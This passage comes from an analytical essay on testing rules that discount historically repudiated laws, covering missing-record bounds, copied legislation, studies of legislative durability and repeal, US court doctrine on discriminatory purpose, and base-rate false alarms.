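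Comparing two groups increases the uncertainty. Suppose that between 10 and 70 per cent of the repudiated laws passed narrowly. Suppose also that 80 of the 100 comparison laws have recorded votes, 8 of them narrow. Any number of the 20 unrecorded votes could have been narrow, so the comparison share lies between 8 and 28 per cent. The share for the repudiated laws could then be as much as 62 percentage points higher or 18 points lower, so the researcher cannot say which group had the larger share of narrow votes.

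Even a large difference is hard to establish this way. Suppose the recorded laws in each group show dissent in 60 and 30 per cent of cases, and a share *m* of the laws in each group is missing. In the worst case, none of the missing repudiated laws met dissent and all of the missing comparison laws did. The repudiated group still shows more dissent only if:

0.6 × (1 − m) > 0.3 × (1 − m) + m

A 30-point gap rules out a difference of zero, or one in the opposite direction, only if *m*, the share of laws in each group with no record, is below about 0.23. It is therefore not enough if a quarter have no record.

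Researchers can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see the effect of each and reject the ones they doubt. If a historian shows that 30 of the 60 unrecorded votes were on local bills that nobody opposed, the highest possible share of narrow votes falls from 70 to 40 per cent. It falls to 25 per cent if researchers also assume that unrecorded votes were narrow no more often than recorded ones. This second assumption is plausible where members demand roll calls on contested bills, but it could be wrong where they avoid roll calls to hide their votes.

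The researcher can also calculate how unequal the documentation would have to be to explain a result. If the researcher finds strong dissent recorded for 54 repudiated laws and 15 comparison laws, the true numbers could be equal only if such dissent was 3.6 times as likely to be documented for the repudiated laws. For example, documentation rates of 90 and 25 per cent would mean that strong dissent existed for 60 laws in each group. An archivist who knows the collections may be able to judge whether such a gap is believable.

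Of these remedies, the separate code and the fixed search plan should come first, because without them a researcher cannot tell what is missing. Weighting or imputation can then provide the main estimate if there is good reason to think that values are missing at random. The researcher should report the bounds beside it in any event, so that readers can see how much of the result depends on that assumption.

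### Few laws, and copied laws

Repudiated laws are rare, so a test may include only a few. With ten laws in each group and no ties, a useless rule would score between about 0.24 and 0.76 on the pairwise measure in 95 per cent of tests, so a result of 0.70 would be weak evidence that the rule works. With 100 laws in each group, the range would be about 0.42 to 0.58.

Those ranges are valid only if each law is an independent test, but legislatures often copy one another. In 1922 the American eugenicist Harry Laughlin published a model law for the compulsory sterilisation of people he considered unfit. Virginia's act of 1924 followed it closely. After the US Supreme Court upheld that act in 1927, other states passed similar laws. If a discounting rule gives Virginia's act a low score, it will probably give the acts that copied it low scores too, so counting each as a new success would exaggerate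 the evidence. The repudiations were not independent either. The governors of several states, including Virginia, apologised for sterilisation within about a year of each other in 2002 and 2003.

A standard formula estimates how many independent laws a set of copies is worth. If *n* laws fall into families of *k* laws each, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of laws in the same family, the effective number is:

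n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Thirty laws in three families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between scores within a family, provide as much evidence as 30 / 5.5, or about five and a half, independent laws. If the copies within each family always scored the same, the thirty laws would provide only as much evidence as three independent laws.

The correlation will differ between fields, so a researcher should estimate it separately for each one. Copied laws may have the same penalties and expiry dates, but each state had its own electorate, debates and vote. If the researcher fits weights on one set of laws and tests them on another, each family of copied laws should stay within one set. Otherwise, the test set will contain near-copies of laws used to fit the weights.

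Laws from one legislature can also depend on one another without any copying. The four Contagious Diseases Acts went through the same Parliament within six years, under the same voting rules for most of that time, so they are closer to one independent case than to four. They also share archives, so a fire that destroyed the petitions against one Act would probably have destroyed the petitions against all four, leaving four gaps in the record with a single cause.

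## How courts and political scientists have used this evidence

Repudiated laws are rare, but Congress often amends and repeals laws, so political scientists have many more of these cases to study. Several have compared how long laws last with the conditions under which they passed, and these studies come closest to a retrospective test. Courts also examine how legislatures made old laws, but usually to decide whether a law is valid rather than how much it reveals about people's values.

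### Why some laws last

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) asked why Congress leaves some significant laws alone and soon changes others. They found that Congress was more likely to amend laws passed under divided government or when the House and Senate were further apart ideologically. They argue that strong, united coalitions can protect their preferred policies from later change, while laws made by diverse coalitions are less durable. Later political conditions, court decisions and features of the law itself also affected the chance of amendment.

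A researcher classifying laws could tell on the day a law passed whether government was divided or unified, but neither condition is clearly a defect. A bill usually needs votes from both parties to pass under divided government, so a discounting rule that rewarded cross-party support would score it higher. Yet Congress is more likely to amend such a law than one passed under unified government. A party that controls every branch can ignore its opponents and still produce a law that lasts.

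The same two political scientists later ran a larger project, and the grants database Grantome reproduces their report on it. They again found that laws lasted longer when they passed under unified government, and also when they were less complex and less divisive. The report gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The finding on divisiveness suits a discounting rule better, since it suggests that laws that met more opposition when they passed tend not to last as long.

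Whyman's dissertation, *The roots of legislative durability* (2016), offers more support for scoring procedure. It traced 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. The most durable provisions had gone through lengthy deliberation, usually in several committees, and Congress had voted on them before the last moments of a session. They also tended to come from bills considered under open rules, which let members propose amendments.

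These results do not show that haste made laws worse, because Congress may leave short-lived measures, such as extensions of expiring programmes, until the end of a session. Whyman also took her data from the United States Code, which first appeared in 1926, so her dataset may miss laws that Congress had repealed by then, such as the Fugitive Slave Act.

### What predicts repeal

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, studied repeals instead of amendments. They catalogued 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per Congress. They explain in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws is as important as looking* (2015) that no government publication lists repeals, so they searched old newspapers and reference books. To estimate what made a law's repeal more likely, they fitted a survival model, the kind medical researchers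 use to study how long patients live.

The most important predictors of repeal were whether the majority party was united and whether it had recently won control of Congress after a long time in the minority. The two reinforced each other. Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after decades without controlling both at once. In those conditions, the model predicts that an increase of one standard deviation in the party's unity would slightly more than triple the probability of repeal, raising it by 208 per cent. A majority that had controlled both chambers for the whole previous decade was no more likely to repeal laws when it was more united.

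Repeal was also more likely once voters had removed the coalition that passed the law, and less likely when the House and Senate were politically far apart. Nearly all of these predictors describe the Congress that repeals a law, so a coder limited to evidence from before a cut-off date could use only the law's subject. Tax laws and war laws were especially likely to be repealed.

In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa draws on a later book with Birkhead and reports little evidence that Congress uses repeals to fix bad laws. He regards lawmakers' claims that it does as "cheap talk" that hides partisan motives. If he is right, a list of repeals is mainly a record of changes in power.

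### Why amendment and repeal are poor stand-ins

Congress can amend or repeal a law without rejecting it as wrong, and an amendment may strengthen it. Congress amended the Chinese Exclusion Act in 1884 to close gaps in it. A study of amendments would count the act as short-lived, although Congress was pursuing the same policy more strictly.

The major repeals include the end of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s, but also the end of the national speed limit and of the Glass-Steagall rules that separated commercial from investment banking. A rule could detect repudiated laws quite well and still appear useless on such a mixed list. Suppose a warning sign is present in 60 per cent of repudiated laws and 30 per cent of all others, and that one repealed law in ten is also repudiated. The sign would then appear in 33 per cent of repealed laws:

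0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.33

That is hardly more than the 30 per cent found among laws that nobody repudiated.

Testing a rule against later repeals can also make a bad rule look good. Ragusa and Birkhead found that Congress often repeals war laws soon after the war ends, when they have served their purpose. A rule that gave a lower rating to every wartime law would therefore seem to predict repeal, even if it had found nothing wrong with those laws.

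Timing is another difficulty. According to Ragusa, repeal is most likely within ten years of passage and much less likely afterwards. But most of the repudiated laws described earlier lasted longer: Parliament kept the Contagious Diseases Act of 1866 for 20 years, Congress kept Public Law 503 for 34 years and Chinese exclusion for 61, and South Africa kept the Natives Land Act for 78. These examples are hand-picked, but a study that followed laws for only a decade would have classed them all as successes.

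Some of the most important conflicts over laws may never produce a campaign for repeal. In *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) identify three major repeal drives in American domestic policy since 1900, against Prohibition, a clause on union membership in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010. They leave aside conflicts over race, slavery and civil rights, partly because these did not lead to repeal drives. They point instead to the Fifteenth Amendment, which officials left unenforced for generations. Newspaper coverage of repeal would therefore be a poor way to find the racial laws that later generations condemned.

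### How courts look for a discriminatory purpose

The Supreme Court's best-known list of evidence about how officials reached a decision comes from *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A developer wanted to build racially integrated housing for people with low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb where 27 of 64,000 residents were Black. The village refused to rezone the land. The Court held that a racially unequal effect did not by itself make the refusal unconstitutional. The challengers had to prove that a discriminatory purpose was one of the village's motives, and the Court listed evidence that could help prove it.

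| Kind of evidence | What a coder could record | Usable at the cut-off date |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the decision | Which groups bear the burden | Only effects people could foresee |
| Historical background | Earlier official acts against the same group | Yes |
| Sequence of events | Dated steps leading to the decision | Yes |
| Departures from normal procedure | Stages skipped or shortened | Yes |
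| Departures from usual criteria | Reasons that would normally have led to a different decision | Yes |
| Legislative or administrative history | Speeches, minutes and reports from the time | Yes |

The Court's example of a suspicious sequence of events was a town that had always zoned a site for apartments but changed the zoning when it learned of plans for integrated housing. Arlington Heights, by contrast, had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959. Its planning commission had followed the usual procedure and held extra hearings, so the village won. If the challengers had proved a racial motive, the village could still have won by proving that it would have made the same decision without that motive.

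The list omits the size of the vote and who could vote. These facts are less useful to a court looking for motive, because a legislature elected by only part of the population may pass many laws without intending to harm the rest. Applying a discounting rule does not require establishing motive, which is an advantage because two coders are more likely to agree on who could vote in 1901 than on what legislators secretly wanted.

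In *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985), the Court applied the same approach to Alabama's 1901 constitution, which took the vote from people convicted of any crime "involving moral turpitude", including minor ones such as passing a bad cheque. The president of the constitutional convention had said in his opening speech that the aim was to establish white supremacy within the limits of federal law. The Court unanimously struck down the provision.

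A coder could use the speech, which came months before the constitution took effect. The Court also relied on evidence that by January 1903 the provision had disenfranchised about ten times as many Black people as white people, and on its unequal effect in the 1980s. A coder would have to leave out these later figures, though a court has good reason to consider them.

*Hunter v. Underwood* raises a further problem for a retrospective test. Judges struck down the Alabama provision partly because of how it was made, so the same speech could be the basis for both its label as a repudiated law and its low score. Researchers should therefore exclude laws that courts struck down because of their origins, or report them separately.

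Whether a law is struck down also depends on whether somebody challenges it. The project report on Grantome found that laws were more likely to reach the courts if they passed under divided government, or if they were both divisive and complex. Suppose judges strike down a tenth of the laws they review, regardless of how close the vote was. If challengers take 40 of 100 narrowly passed laws to court but only 10 of 100 that passed easily, judges will strike down four of the narrowly passed laws and one of the others. A rule that counted a narrow vote against a law would seem to work, even though the difference came entirely from which laws were challenged.

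### When a legislature passes the same law again

Courts have disagreed about whether re-enacting a law that was first passed for a discriminatory purpose removes its *taint*, the legal term for the effect of that purpose on the law's validity. Congress first made it a crime for a deported person to re-enter the United States without permission in 1929, and included a similar crime in the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952. In *United States v. Carrillo-Lopez*, a man charged under the 1952 law argued that its history made it unconstitutional.

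In 2021 Miranda Du, a federal judge in Nevada, agreed with him and dismissed the charge. The government had conceded that prejudice helped motivate the 1929 law, so the dispute was mainly about the 1952 law. Du found that Congress had kept the crime with little debate and without confronting its racist origins. Her other evidence included a Justice Department letter that used a slur for Mexican migrants.

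The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed her ruling in 2023. It treated the 1952 law as a separate decision by a different Congress and presumed that Congress had acted in good faith. The challenger therefore had to prove that prejudice motivated the 1952 Congress, and the court found that Congress's silence about 1929 did not prove it. Other federal appeals courts have also upheld the statute.

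Both principles have awkward results if applied without exception. If re-enactment always removed the taint, a legislature could remove it from any law by copying that law into a new code, but if re-enactment never did, no later legislature could adopt a useful rule that an earlier one had passed for bad reasons.

A researcher can include both the 1929 and 1952 laws in the dataset, giving the 1952 law its own row, its own cut-off date, and a field for whether legislators debated, changed or merely copied the inherited text. The researcher should not, however, count the two laws as independent cases. Congress passed the 1952 act over President Truman's veto by 278 votes to 113 in the House and 57 to 26 in the Senate. But members were voting on a code that covered most of immigration law, so these majorities are weak evidence of support for one inherited crime.

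Partial changes are harder to interpret. Mississippi's 1890 constitution took the right to vote from people convicted of certain crimes. Voters removed burglary from the list in 1950 and added rape and murder in 1968. Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that these votes had removed the taint from the whole list, and reaffirmed this in 2022. But voters had no chance to reject the rest of the list in either vote, and in 1950 few Black Mississippians could vote. A coder should therefore treat each vote as evidence only about the words it changed.

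### An 1865 Black Code as evidence

The cases so far concern whether a law is valid. In *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026), the Supreme Court considered an old law as evidence of what people had once accepted, which is much closer to what a discounting rule is for. Hawaii had barred people with concealed-carry permits from bringing guns onto private property open to the public, such as shops, unless the owner expressly allowed it. The Court struck down Hawaii's law by six votes to three on 25 June, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Amendment Roundup* (2026).

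Under the test the Supreme Court adopted in *Bruen* (2022), a government must show that a gun restriction fits the country's historical tradition. Hawaii therefore cited older laws, including an 1865 Louisiana statute that banned carrying firearms on anyone's "premises or plantations" without the owner's consent. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Perversity of Citing The Black Codes To Defend Gun-Control Laws* (2026) reports that Hawaii's lawyer, Neal Katyal, called the Louisiana statute a "dead ringer" for Hawaii's own law.

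The statute was one of the Black Codes, which Southern states passed after the Civil War to keep formerly enslaved people subordinate. SCOTUSblog notes that some of these laws did not mention race. The passage Hawaii quoted did not mention it either, so someone who read only that passage could mistake the law for an ordinary protection of landowners.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, gave the statute no weight. According to The New Republic's *The Supreme Court’s Gun Rulings Are Cherry-Picking American History*, he thought the law was an isolated example and called it a "tainted artifact" that could not show how people originally understood the right to bear arms. A discounting rule should consider these reasons separately, because a single law may be poor evidence of a national tradition even if the legislature passed it fairly, and an unfair law does not become fair when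 other legislatures copy it.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett reached the same result without deciding whether the Black Codes were legitimate evidence. Law & Crime's *Barrett slams Hawaii for using 'vile laws' to illegally ban public carry* quotes her argument that an old law must resemble the modern one in purpose as well as method. The Black Codes existed to subordinate freed people, and Hawaii claimed no such purpose, so the codes did not help its case. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch joined that part of her opinion.

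Hawaii also cited eighteenth-century laws against carrying guns on other people's land. Alito dismissed them as mostly about unauthorised hunting, while Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, thought their purpose was close enough to that of Hawaii's law. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, also accepted Hawaii's historical comparisons, according to The New Republic. She argued that the majority had not applied its own test faithfully.

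The Court's treatment of the Louisiana statute is a precedent for discounting a law because of its origin, but Alito's approach is all or nothing and depends on identifying a racist purpose. He also drew on the intentions of the Republicans who wrote the Fourteenth Amendment, which Congress proposed in 1866, whereas a coder scoring the statute could use no evidence from after 1865. The limits on voting would be enough to justify a low score, because no Black person in Louisiana could vote for the legislature that passed the statute. Under the same rule, the coder would also have to consider who elected the colonial assemblies that passed the hunting laws, since women, enslaved people and many poorer men had no vote there.

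### False alarms when repudiation is rare

Judges usually see laws that somebody already has reason to suspect, and a retrospective test may include equal numbers of repudiated laws and comparison laws. In an entire statute book, however, very few laws will ever be repudiated. For a system that learns from the whole book, a warning sign that works well on a balanced sample can be wrong about most of the laws it flags.

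If a sign is present in 60 per cent of repudiated laws and 30 per cent of others, a test with 100 laws of each sort will flag 60 repudiated laws and 30 others. The flag is therefore right for 60 of the 90 laws, or 67 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that 2 per cent of laws are repudiated. Among 1,000 laws, the sign flags 12 of the 20 repudiated ones and 294 of the other 980. The flag is right for only 12 of 306 laws, or about 4 per cent. In general, if a share *p* of laws is repudiated, the proportion of flagged laws that are repudiated is:

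0.6*p* / (0.6*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*))

| Share of all laws repudiated | Share of flagged laws repudiated |
|---|---|
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 3.9% |
| 0.25% | 0.5% |

The lowest row may be the most realistic for US federal law. Ragusa and Birkhead catalogued 89 major repeals. Even if all of them had been repudiations, they would equal only about 0.25 per cent of the roughly 35,000 public statutes that Congress passed between 1891 and 1994. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different periods, one repeal can remove several laws, and the list omits minor repeals.

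The pairwise measure does not reveal this problem, because for this sign it is 0.65 whether repudiated laws are half of the total or one in 1,000. Overall accuracy does not reveal it either. If 2 per cent of laws were repudiated, a rule that never flagged anything would classify 98 per cent of laws correctly, compared with about 70 per cent for the warning sign. A researcher should therefore also report how many laws a rule would flag in an ordinary statute book and how many of those flags would be wrong.

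The sign still roughly doubles the chance that a law will be repudiated, from 2 to 3.9 per cent. That might justify giving the law slightly less weight, but halving its weight would be hard to defend on this evidence alone. A larger reduction would be easier to justify if many unjust laws never drew an apology. For example, if a tenth of all laws were unjust and the sign were as good at identifying them as it is at identifying repudiated laws, 18 per cent of laws with the sign would be unjust.

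Several signs together could predict repudiation better than one. Each independent sign of this strength doubles the odds of repudiation, which start at 1 to 49 when 2 per cent of laws are repudiated. A law with five such signs would have a 40 per cent chance of being repudiated, and one with six a 57 per cent chance. But signs are seldom independent. A rushed bill often skips stages and leaves people no time to petition, so three fields in the dataset may describe one defect.
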